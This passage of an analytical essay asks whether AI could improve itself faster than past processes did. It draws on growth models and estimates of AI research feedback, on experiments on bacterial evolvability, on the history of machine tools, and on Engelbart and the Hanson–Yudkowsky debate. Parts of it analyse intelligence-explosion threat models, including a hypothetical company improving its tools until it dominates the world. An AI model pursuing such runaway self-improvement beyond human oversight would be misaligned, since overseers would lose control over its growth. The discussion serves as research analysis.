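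Growth can be faster than any exponential without having an asymptote. In the simple growth equation the two always go together, because raising A to a power above 1 produces both. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. With a fixed generation time, growth is faster than any exponential whenever doubling A more than doubles the gain from each trip around the loop by a large enough margin, but it never reaches an asymptote. Ord's example is an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. This growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would not reach infinity on any date.

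Progress without an asymptote could still be fast enough to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Ord's result implies that an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves throughout its growth, so finding that r is above 1 today is evidence of a possible explosion but cannot confirm one.

### Published estimates

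Empirical studies often estimate the ratio λ/β instead of r. The ratio is above 1 exactly when r is. When progress is steady, researchers can calculate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a parameter of this kind in 2025 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past software progress, including Eth and Davidson's, do not show that software progress would accelerate by itself with only human researchers. Traditional industries fall further short of such acceleration.

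Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, the border between slowing down and speeding up, because they assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled every year. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect differ widely, partly because some cover only a model's initial training and others cover every stage. If research effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency gives a ratio of about 0.8, a 3.5-fold gain gives 1.1 and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. With λ at 0.6, this range would put r between about 0.9 and 1.3. The published evidence is therefore compatible with every regime in the growth equation.

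Adding other loops makes acceleration easier. Davidson and colleagues model a network in which progress in one kind of research raises productivity in others, while higher economic output pays for more research. Two sectors can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose progress in software depends on the level of software to the power 0.7 and the level of hardware to the power 0.4, and the reverse holds for hardware. If the two advance at the same rate, each grows as its own level to the power 1.1.

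Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and find that complete automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to an asymptote within six years. Given Ord's result, this is best read as meaning that some limit outside the model would have to take effect within that time.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives rough probabilities, based on judgement, that each loop alone would sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The ranking makes sense because a company can build more factories of an existing kind without new ideas. But factories take years to build, so the loop most likely to accelerate is also one of the slowest. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing research on the economics of advanced AI, similarly conclude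 that automating production would robustly raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not transform the economy.

### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the loop at AI companies had become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would accelerate progress even without more staff or computing power. In the 15 September 2026 version of their paper, they find that it had not, but that feedback appeared to be getting stronger. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining scores from many benchmarks.

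Suppose one extra index point raises research effort by some unknown percentage. With the ratio λ/β at 1, efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds an estimated 0.065 points or so, based on the relation between computing power and index scores across past models. The extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to produce at least one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

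The paper estimates the actual percentage from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. For the end, it uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a little under 0.6 points on the first trip round the loop and less on each later trip. The feedback fades, but it is still substantial because the original point eventually becomes more than two.

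Some of these inputs probably overstate the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would lower the result to about 4% per point. A gain in engineers' productivity also overstates the gain in research, because research depends on more than engineers' work.

Other inputs could put the loop above the required figure. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the required figure falls from 15% to about 7%, and a loop at 9% would already be self-sustaining. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, since newer models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point. The calculation also omits economic feedback,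 including the chips that companies buy with revenue from better models.

In a July note, written after an earlier version of the paper came out, two of its co-authors at METR called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several reasons why progress might accelerate only briefly, but they found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The finding is therefore weak evidence that feedback was below the threshold in September 2026, and weaker evidence that it will stay there. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial to directly measure the most uncertain number in the calculation, which is how much an extra unit of capability adds to researchers' productivity.

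## Evolution changing its own capacity to evolve

Premise 2 holds that nothing in evolution improved its own improver the way AI might. The most likely counterexample is a change in *evolvability*, the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. If evolvability has evolved, natural selection has altered the supply of variation it works on. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* points out that evolution would then help create the conditions that make evolution possible.

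The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the term "evolvability" in a 1988 essay about a computer program that bred stick figures called biomorphs. Each figure grew from a few numerical genes according to fixed rules, and Dawkins chose which offspring would breed. Some shapes never appeared, however long he bred, because the growth rules could not produce them. When he added rules for symmetry and repeated body segments, many new shapes became possible. He suggested that the development of real embryos had occasionally changed in a similar way, and that lineages whose development could produce more new forms left more descendants.

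In 1996, Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg defined evolvability more exactly, as the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement. They based this definition on computer scientists' finding that random mutation and selection often fail to improve programs or chip designs, because almost every random change breaks them. They argued that evolvability depends mainly on how changes in genes change the organism.

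### How heredity affects the supply of useful variation

Some genes set the mutation rate because they code for the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. According to *Changing Mutation Rates*, a page from the LTEE, a long-running experiment on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the ancestral strain makes about one error per ten billion DNA letters in each generation. Its genome has about five million letters, so roughly one new cell in 2,000 carries a new mutation. A mutation that disables a repair gene can raise the mutation rate a hundredfold.

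Sexual recombination brings existing mutations together rather than creating new ones. In a population that reproduces only by cell division, two useful mutations that arise in different cells end up in competing lines, and one of them usually disappears with its line. Sex can put both into one descendant. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) cites laboratory work in which *E. coli* populations with engineered recombination and raised mutation rates adapted faster than ordinary ones.

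Other mechanisms concentrate mutations where they are likely to help. Where a short DNA sequence repeats several times in a row, the copying machinery tends to slip and add or drop a repeat. Inside a gene, such a slip can switch the gene off, and another slip can switch it back on. Many disease-causing bacteria have these hypermutable stretches, called *contingency loci*, in genes that affect their contact with the host. A bacterium with ten such independent switches can produce descendants with any of 1,024 on-off combinations, some of which may escape an immune response that kills the rest.

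Modular development limits a mutation's side effects by confining its changes to one part of the body. If a mutation alters ten traits at random, with an even chance of harming each one, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming none. If modular development confines the change to two traits, that chance rises to 1 in 4.

### Bacteria that mutate faster

Since 1988, Richard Lenski and his successors have kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one strain, in flasks with a little glucose. Every day they transfer a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where it regrows for about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive and compare with its descendants (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*).

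By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had become *mutators*, with about a hundred times the ancestral rate of single-letter mutations. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017), who studied these populations, dates the first three cases to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. He also asks whether the mutators spread by direct selection, by chance or by "hitchhiking" on other mutations.

According to the LTEE's own account of hitchhiking, far more mutations do harm than good, so a mutator has a fitness disadvantage of about 1%, and most mutator lines die out. But repair genes break often enough that a large population always contains some mutators, perhaps 0.05% of its cells. Each mutator is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next highly beneficial mutation, so mutators produce it about 5% of the time. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so the broken repair gene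 spreads along with the beneficial mutation. After 14 such takeovers, the chance that at least one came from a mutator exceeds 50%. Mutators are also hard to displace. Once they make up half of the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next takeover will also come from one of them.

Maddamsetti and Grant likewise think the mutator genes probably spread through their link to beneficial mutations rather than any benefit of their own. Yet mutators started those takeovers far more often than expected from their numbers, because they produced more variation. In that limited sense, the bacteria's evolvability affected which of them survived. But nothing adjusted the mutation rate to a useful value, since the change that spread was a defect in DNA repair.

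The defect did not always last. Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, followed one mutator population in which two lines independently cut the mutation rate by about half. Harmful mutations then lowered fitness by about 0.5% instead of 1%, though the bacteria still mutated about 50 times as fast as the ancestor. In another population, Maddamsetti and Grant found that a repeated sequence in a repair gene regained its original length, which returned mutation rates to roughly the ancestral level. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that mutation rates in *E. coli* also rise under severe ethanol stress and fall again after the cells adapt.

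A higher mutation rate does not always help adaptation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) evolved strains with four different mutation rates for 3,000 generations. Modest increases in the rate helped the bacteria adapt, but further increases hindered them, and the tipping point lay within the range of rates found in the wild. A strain with a higher rate produces more mutations in each generation, but the average mutation is no more likely to be beneficial.

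### Weaker bacteria with more room to improve

Lines with the same mutation rate can also differ in evolvability. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived a sample from generation 500 of one of Lenski's populations and selected two clones from a line that later took over and two from lines that later died out. In direct competition, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, a disadvantage that should have eliminated them within about another 350 generations.

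To test whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations. They estimated that the first beneficial mutations to spread would have reduced the winners' deficit to about 4.5%. By the end, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers', though they were not fitter in every comparison.

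The winners and losers differed in how their mutations combined, not in how fast they mutated. When the researchers sequenced four descendants of each group, they found 16 new mutations among the winners and 15 among the losers. Each group had its own mutation in a gene that affects the coiling of DNA. A later mutation in another gene, *spoT*, raised fitness by about 9% in the ancestral strain and by a similar amount in the winners, but had no significant effect in the losers. *spoT* mutations turned up in 6 of 20 evolved winners and in none of 20 evolved losers.

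Woods and colleagues call this second-order selection for evolvability, meaning selection among lines according to what they can become. However, the winners had kept a capacity to evolve that the ancestor already had. The *spoT* mutation also helped the ancestor, while the changes that gave the losers faster early progress removed most of its benefit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection can preserve evolvability than that it can create it. Barrick told Science News that evolution "has no foresight" (*In evolution, last really can be first*).

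*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* criticizes the fitness tests for covering only about seven generations each, once at the start of the replay and once at the end. A direct test of long-term success would mix genetically tagged winners and losers and count their descendants hundreds of generations later. The replays suggest that the winners' takeover was repeatable, but they did not reproduce it.

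### Selection between lineages

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that selection can build evolvability. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can take two forms that suit different conditions. One produces a lot of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of a liquid, while the other produces none and colonises the mat. The researchers made lineages evolve back and forth between the two. They gave each lineage six days to produce a mutant that made no cellulose, started a new culture from one such mutant, and gave that culture three days to produce a mat-former. If a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

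The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at its 48th transition. Two evolved broken repair genes, which raised their mutation rates across the genome 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth, the general mutation rate stayed the same, but one short stretch of DNA came to mutate about 10,000 times as fast as before.

That stretch arose in several steps. At first the lineages switched form through mutations in many genes, and some of these routes were dead ends because the next mutation could not undo the last. Over time most switches came to involve a single regulatory gene. Some mutations weakened the gene's protein, and later ones compensated by making cells transcribe the gene more often, eventually at about 30 times the ancestor's rate. Each mutation spread because it produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. But frequent transcription also makes copying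 errors more likely, and one such error duplicated a seven-letter sequence and switched the gene off.

The duplicate made further slips much more likely, and a slip that removed the duplicate switched the gene back on. Cells with the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next transition as cells that had switched through other mutations. Once lineages started switching this way, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per transition.

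Barnett and colleagues then founded 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy of the sequence. They made the task harder by reducing the population size by a factor of 30 and allowing only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, and all of those failed the second. The lineages that lasted had made their first switch by adding three more copies. After ten transitions, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

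*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review, takes the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product of evolution. The experiment does show that selection can build, step by step, a trait that enhances evolvability. But Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think such strict selection between lineages is probably limited in nature. All four groups would have died out early if they had not replaced extinct lineages with copies of survivors. They expect similar conditions mainly among pathogens, which repeatedly pass from host to host in small numbers and face the same immune defences each time.

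The improvement was also narrow. The bacteria became very good at returning to two forms that their ancestors had already taken many times. They may also have become somewhat better at other kinds of adaptation. Among switches to the cellulose-free form, 21% of those that used the repeats came with additional mutations, compared with 6% of those that did not. At least some of these mutations were beneficial, and they were probably more common because an early switch left more time for useful mutations to spread. This is a spillover from one kind of improvement to others, but the experiment does not show that it grew from round to round.

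### Selected for, or a by-product?

Biologists disagree about how often natural selection increases evolvability because of its later benefits. Draghi and Wagner (2009) list Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy among those who question whether selection can favour a trait for a future benefit, and note that others accept this only for selection between groups. The dispute is partly verbal, and Draghi and Wagner (2008) complain of confusion over what evolvability means and how to measure it. But there are also good reasons to expect this kind of selection to be weak.

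A mutation that affects only evolvability does not benefit its current bearer. As Andreas Wagner (2022) explains, selection can act on it only indirectly, through later mutations, and this indirect selection is weaker than selection on immediate effects. A mutation that increases evolvability may also reduce fitness. If a line has a 1% disadvantage per generation, its size relative to its competitors falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations, and to less than 1% after 500. If a beneficial mutation that could save the line takes longer than that to arise, the line will probably die out first.

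Sex further weakens selection for genes that raise the mutation rate. In an asexual line, such a mutator gene stays with every beneficial mutation it produces. In a sexual species, recombination separates the two in about half of the offspring each generation if they lie on different chromosomes. After ten generations, only about one in 1,000 copies of the beneficial mutation would have stayed with the original mutator gene throughout. The mutator therefore gains little from the beneficial mutation to offset the harmful ones it also causes.

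The geneticist Michael Lynch adds that chance limits how low selection can push the mutation rate, a limit called the *drift barrier*. Selection normally lowers the rate because most mutations with any effect are harmful. But each further reduction brings a smaller benefit, and once that benefit is less than roughly one divided by the effective population size, random differences in who survives and reproduces outweigh it. In the *E. coli* figures, a hundredfold increase in the mutation rate lowers fitness by about 1%, so the normal rate should lower it by about 0.01%, and halving that rate would raise fitness by about 0.005%. Selection could act on that gain in a population of a million but not in one of 10,000. On Lynch's account, mutation rates reflect selection for accurate copying and the size of the population, and any effect on evolvability is incidental. He has also argued that modular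 gene networks can arise without selection for modularity.

A mutation can avoid these problems if it helps its bearer immediately and also improves evolvability, as the mutations that increased transcription in Barnett's bacteria did. Ordinary selection spread them for their immediate effect, and selection between lineages later favoured those in which they had made switching easier. Improved evolvability can therefore start as a by-product and later become an adaptation.

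This also makes the two hard to tell apart after the fact. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Natural Selection*, discuss a yeast prion, a modified protein that produces variation in growth rates across many environments. They ask whether it evolved to make yeast more adaptable. We can't tell from its usefulness alone, because an accidental defect might also produce useful variation.

The by-product account fits mutation rates best, because the mutators arose from broken genes and bacteria often reduced their mutation rates again. Selection for evolvability better explains contingency loci, where the same challenges return regularly and a lineage that fails to meet them dies out. Neither set of results shows why sex or modular development evolved. For premise 2, the dispute affects only whether evolution changed its improver *because* the change made the improver better. Even an accidental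 change in the mutation rate alters the supply of variation for every later generation.

### The major transitions

Larger changes to heredity might challenge premise 2 more seriously than any experiment in a flask. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight of them in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Separate genes joined into chromosomes, DNA took over the storage of information from RNA, asexual populations became sexual, and single cells formed animals, plants and fungi. The last of the eight is the appearance of human language. In many of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Many also changed how information passes between generations.

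Such transitions made new forms of life possible, much as Dawkins's new growth rules made new biomorphs possible. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry nevertheless insisted that each transition must be explained by its immediate advantage to the units that underwent it, rather than by its benefits to life a billion years later.

Yudkowsky treats these changes as rare exceptions. In a June 2008 post, he wrote that selection acts on genes, but genes do not generally improve the process of selection. His exceptions are cells, DNA and sexual recombination. Biologists organise the history of life around these, which he takes as a sign of both their power and their rarity. Eight transitions in nearly four billion years is about one every 500 million years. He also thinks they were simple improvements by human standards, the kind a good programmer would think of in the first ten minutes of designing such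 a system. After each one, random variation and differential reproduction continued as before.

This is mostly right, but it depends partly on how Yudkowsky describes the process. Biologists call any differential reproduction of heritable variants "natural selection", so no change to heredity could have replaced it, even one that made adaptation much faster. One could describe AI research just as abstractly, as people or machines proposing changes, testing them and keeping the best, and then AI would not replace the core process of research either. To show that evolution's improver stayed nearly fixed, Yudkowsky needs evidence that the transitions did not make later improvements arrive much faster, and nobody has a good measure of that over billions of years.

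Generation time, one part of the loop, clearly grew longer in the lineage that led to humans. A bacterium in Lenski's experiment divides about every three and a half hours, while a human generation takes about 25 years, some 60,000 times as long. Large, multicellular bodies made intelligence possible but greatly lengthened generation time, whereas an AI that sped up its own development would shorten the time between its own generations.

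### Brains and genomes

Until very recently, evolved brains did not redesign the genomes that build brains. If they had, premise 2 would be false even on a strict reading. Brains did affect which genes spread, through mate choice and culture. When some human populations took up dairying, for example, genes that let adults digest milk became more common. But this changed only which variants succeeded; mutation and recombination still produced them. Plant and animal breeders also worked mostly with whatever variation turned up.

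Brains, the most capable product of evolution, have had almost no direct control over their own design for nearly all of their history. Biologists learned to insert chosen genes into organisms only in the 1970s, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not to improve their brains. Even if embryo editing did raise a child's intelligence, the child would need about two decades to become a researcher.

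### Three kinds of recursive improvement

The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) stresses the similarities instead. It maps three processes that made humans more capable onto three kinds of recursive self-improvement in AI.

- Genetic evolution corresponds to changes in an AI's code, design and hardware. These affect how capable the system could become with the best data and enough computing power.
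- Cultural evolution corresponds to the reuse of anything that saves later thought, such as proofs, software tools and training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, improved in this way while its design stayed fixed.
- Cooperative evolution corresponds to specialisation. Dividing up the work frees resources, which a group can use to grow and specialise further. The paper's example is that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

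On this reading, recursive improvement has several precedents, and AI differs from them mainly in speed. Human genes change slowly, so most of the recent growth in human abilities has come from culture and cooperation. But AI systems have "fine-grained and rapid access to modifying their genetic setup", so genetic improvement could matter much more for them than it did for people.

The mapping is useful, but it weakens premise 2 less than it first appears to. The cultural and cooperative kinds describe how people built up knowledge, tools and institutions, so they mostly bear on premise 3, which concerns technology. The genetic kind compares what changes (a genome or a program) but not what makes the change. Mutation alters a genome without using the abilities that the genome produces, whereas an AI that rewrites its own training code uses its abilities to decide what to rewrite. Premise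 2 asserts this difference, and Genewein and colleagues' remark about rapid access depends on it.

They also do not use human evolution to estimate how fast AI will improve. They say the dynamics of RSI are poorly understood, and that it may fizzle out quickly or the resources it needs may grow explosively. They suggest working out "recursive improvement scaling laws" to predict the later course of AI self-improvement from its early stages. The structure it shares with evolution may help researchers list the possible loops, but does not give them a growth rate.

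### The four questions applied to evolution

Evolution's products do affect the process that improves them. A bacterium's enzymes copy the DNA from which the next generation makes its enzymes, so a change to the copying process affects all later variation.

How much of the improver's work organisms do depends on the task. They copy and recombine their own genes, and occasionally concentrate mutations in useful places. They do very little searching of the kind a researcher does, because they do not work out which mutation would help and then make it. The environment does most of the selecting, although that environment includes other organisms, and mate choice is a partial exception.

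Measurements from Lenski's flasks show that one round of improvement does not make the next easier. Lenski and colleagues tested a power law that earlier researchers had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. In that curve, fitness rises by about 46% in the first 10,000 generations but by only about another 16% in the following 40,000. Beneficial mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already well adapted. In the growth equation, the curve has a returns parameter, r, of about −9.5, so a 1% gain in fitness reduces the speed of further gains by about 9%. The exact figure depends on how biologists measure fitness and is not comparable with estimates of r for AI, but it is far below the threshold for acceleration.

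Average fitness in the flasks kept rising, however, by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. That was slightly more than the power law predicted and well above the 1.3% implied by a rival curve with a fixed ceiling. Faster mutation made little difference at that stage. Of the nine populations Lenski and colleagues tested, the three mutators gained 5.9% on average and the other six gained 4.7%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in so few populations. Mutators had a clearer advantage earlier in the experiment, but even then a hundredfold supply of mutations did not make adaptation anywhere near a hundred times as fast, because in an asexual population many of the extra beneficial mutations compete with one another and only a few can spread through the whole population.

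These results come from bacteria in a constant environment, which is a poor model of the history of life. In nature, other species and changing conditions keep creating new problems and opportunities, and a major transition can make many new designs possible. The results are therefore good evidence that feedback can coexist with steadily slower progress, but we cannot infer from them whether evolution as a whole has slowed or sped up.

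Barnett's bacteria come closest to changing the improver for the sake of improvement. Selection kept a hypermutable stretch of DNA because it helped lineages adapt, although the researchers had to enforce competition between lineages to get that result. No bacterium aimed to become more evolvable, and no other organism changed heredity with that aim before genetic engineering. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that evolution never altered its own capacity to evolve, but true if it means that, until the last few decades, no product of evolution used its abilities to redesign the process that had produced it.

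## Tools used to make better tools

Premise 3 is that nothing in the ordinary development of technology has improved itself in the way AI might. The oldest test of this premise is the machine tool, a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe. Toolmakers build machine tools from parts cut on earlier ones, so a more precise lathe can help to make an even more precise one.

### How tools became more exact

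James Watt worked out his main improvement to the steam engine, the separate condenser, within a day or two in 1765, but then struggled for about ten years to build a profitable full-sized engine. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, traces the delay mainly to the cylinder. The piston had to fit tightly or steam would escape past it, but one of Watt's cylinders, 18 inches across, was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another. Watt stuffed the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats, but steam still leaked out.

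The boring machines of the time could not correct this. The engineer John Smeaton's 1769 machine for boring cannon carried its cutters on a long bar with no fixed support at the far end, so they followed any crookedness in the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson ran a heavier bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. The bar guided the cutters in a straight line, even through a crooked casting. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder from Wilkinson was nowhere off by more than the thickness of an old shilling. If that coin was about a millimetre thick, the error had fallen from about 2% of the diameter to less than 0.1%.

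Wilkinson bought the first engine that Boulton and Watt built at their Soho works and used it to work the bellows at one of his ironworks. A better boring machine had made the engine practical, and the engine then helped to produce the iron that cylinders and boring machines were made from.

Long, accurate screws were just as hard to make. A workman at Soho made one seven feet long by wrapping marked paper round a cylinder, punching the line of the thread through it and cutting out the groove with a chisel and file. He then cast a soft metal nut around the rough thread and fixed cutters to the nut, so that the screw's own thread guided the cutters that finished it.

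Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, mechanized this work. In a screw-cutting lathe, a metal rod rotates while a master screw, or lead screw, moves a cutting tool along it. Maudslay made his first lead screws by pressing a slanted knife against rotating cylinders of wood, tin or brass. He built the best of them into a lathe in about 1797. His lathe of about 1800 had 28 interchangeable gear wheels, so one lead screw with 30 threads per inch could produce many different threads. To cut 60 threads per inch, for example, the operator chose gears that turned the lead screw once for every two turns of the rod.

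Maudslay used lathes like this one to cut the best screws anyone had yet made. One was five feet long, with 50 threads per inch, and instrument makers used it to mark the scales of astronomical instruments. Its nut gripped 600 threads at once, which would have averaged out small errors in individual threads. Maudslay also built a bench micrometer around a screw. According to his assistant James Nasmyth, it could show differences of a thousandth of an inch, about a fortieth of the thickness of Boulton's shilling.

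However, a lathe copies the errors of its lead screw into whatever it cuts. If tools could only copy, no generation of tools could be more accurate than the last. Von Neumann had a similar fear about machines, that they would build only machines simpler than themselves.

The three-plate method gets round this problem for flat surfaces. Workers rub two iron plates together and scrape away the high points until the plates fit. They may still not be flat, because a slightly domed plate fits a slightly hollow one. A third plate exposes the fault. If the domed plate fits the third plate as well, the third must also be hollow, and two hollow plates touch only at their edges. The workers therefore keep comparing and scraping until every pair fits, which can happen only if all three plates are flat. (They also have to turn the plates between comparisons, because a slight twist can otherwise escape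 notice.)

Engineers usually credit this method to Joseph Whitworth, the leading British toolmaker of the nineteenth century, but Nasmyth wrote that Maudslay's workers already used it and that it was probably very old. The plates don't have to start flat, and the scraper doesn't have to be exact. The extra precision comes from comparing the plates to expose errors and from workers who know how to remove them.

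According to Roe, most of the progress in machine tools came in a single generation, from about 1800 to 1840. In 1775 a machinist's equipment was much as it had been for generations, and by 1850 it was largely the same as in Roe's own day. Later toolmakers refined the machines but changed few of the principles. Using tools to make better ones contributed to this rapid progress but was not its only cause. Roe attributes the speed to new demand for accurate tools from textile mills, steam engines and railways, and to toolmakers passing their experience from shop to shop.

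### From guns to bicycles to cars

Toolmakers also carried solutions between industries. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles serve different purposes, but their manufacturers all need to turn, drill, mill and grind metal. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and also emphasises collective learning, in which competing toolmakers build a pool of knowledge that many industries can use.

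Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, gives many examples of one industry using tools and methods developed in another. Thomas Blanchard's lathe for carving gunstocks also worked well for shoe lasts, the wooden forms on which shoemakers shape shoes, and by 1849 he had won a lawsuit against someone who copied it for that purpose. A government armoury was forging metal with shaped dies by 1827, and sewing-machine makers took up die forging in 1856. Albert Pope made his first bicycles in 1878 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory. Manufacturers later used lathes designed for bicycle hubs to make crankpins for locomotives. After 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30% of all machine tools.

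In this way, one industry's customers paid for tools that later industries could use. Some of the benefits also returned to the toolmakers indirectly. Until about 1840, high freight costs meant that most American machine shops sold only locally, and each had to make many kinds of machine. Railways widened their market and let them specialise, and some machine shops had built locomotives for those railways.

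Solutions sometimes spread slowly. In the early 1800s Maudslay built 44 machines for making ships' pulley blocks at Portsmouth dockyard. According to Roe, they were a brilliant success and an early example of manufacture with interchangeable parts, but they had little influence on other British manufacturers for two generations. In 1855 the British imported gun-making machinery from the United States and called the method the "American" system.

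### What the tools left to people

Machine tools did more and more of the cutting, but people still had to think of the next tool, design it and find someone who needed it. A lathe could cut a more accurate screw, for example, but Maudslay had to realize that such a screw would make a better micrometer.

Toolmakers got better at this work, mostly by learning from one another. Whitworth, Nasmyth and Joseph Clement all worked for Maudslay. In his own shop, Clement fixed the number of threads per inch for each size of screw. Whitworth, who had also worked for Clement, then standardised screw threads throughout England. Better tools gave these men more to learn from but did not improve their ability to learn.

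Still, making the parts was sometimes slower than thinking of them. Watt had his idea almost at once and then waited years for a good cylinder. In the fifteenth century, Leonardo da Vinci had sketched many of the machine tools that were built later, although Roe finds their proportions laughable. Wilkinson's boring machine made such a difference because boring was the bottleneck at the time. As machining improved, design and demand would have accounted for more of the remaining delay.

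### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an American computer engineer, wanted to speed up the thinking as well. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems. He meant a whole way of working that combined human hunches and trial and error with powerful concepts and electronic aids, rather than a set of isolated tricks (quoted in slides by Nielsen, 2015).

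Engelbart's plan was recursive because his team would be the first to use the software they developed, and would use it to develop better software. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included the mouse, email, video conferencing and linked documents like those that now make up the web. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Engelbart and Ruilifson were still promoting the plan three decades after the demonstration, in *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999). Paul Saffo, who introduced their talk, said the industry had yet to work out how to use some of Engelbart's original ideas.

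In November 2008, Hanson used the example of Engelbart to question whether a small project could improve itself until it overtook the world. In posts reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says that one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form cycles, and when a cycle is short and its links are strong, the tools may improve one another very quickly. Such bursts usually end, and Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

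Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to push a set of tools through such a burst, keeping its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Engelbart seemed to have everything such a company would need. He understood the potential of computers before almost anyone else, he led a skilled team, and its tools were unusually well suited to improving one another. Yet his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

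Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He doubts that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. The history of machine tools supports him. Rosenberg complained that economists pay too much attention to dramatic breakthroughs and too little to the cumulative effect of small improvements.

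Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. A word processor saves a writer from retyping pages, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, and people do that with mental processes that the software cannot change. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing with the typewriter's limitations, a tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive.

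A company like UberTool also gets most of its progress from outside. It buys its chips and electricity from other companies and cannot improve them itself. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own research 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky imagines a 50% productivity gain that leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Together, these gains make the company about 67% more productive, which is little help against an outside world with a thousand times as many people. The company's reproduction number, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the term, is far below 1.

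Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made office workers only 10% more productive than those in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50% gain would not matter much here unless it also helped people produce further gains. Whether it did so is the right test, but neither of them had measured how much the tools had sped up toolmaking. Engelbart's team is also only one case, and because it lost its funding, it is hard to tell whether its tools did little to speed up further improvement or the work ended too soon to show it.

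Their two explanations for Engelbart's failure are compatible, but they imply different things about AI. If he failed because his tools could not do the thinking, AI that thinks well would remove the obstacle. If he failed because he lacked thousands of small insights from other people, the AI would also have to produce those insights itself, perhaps by running as many copies that each try out many uses.

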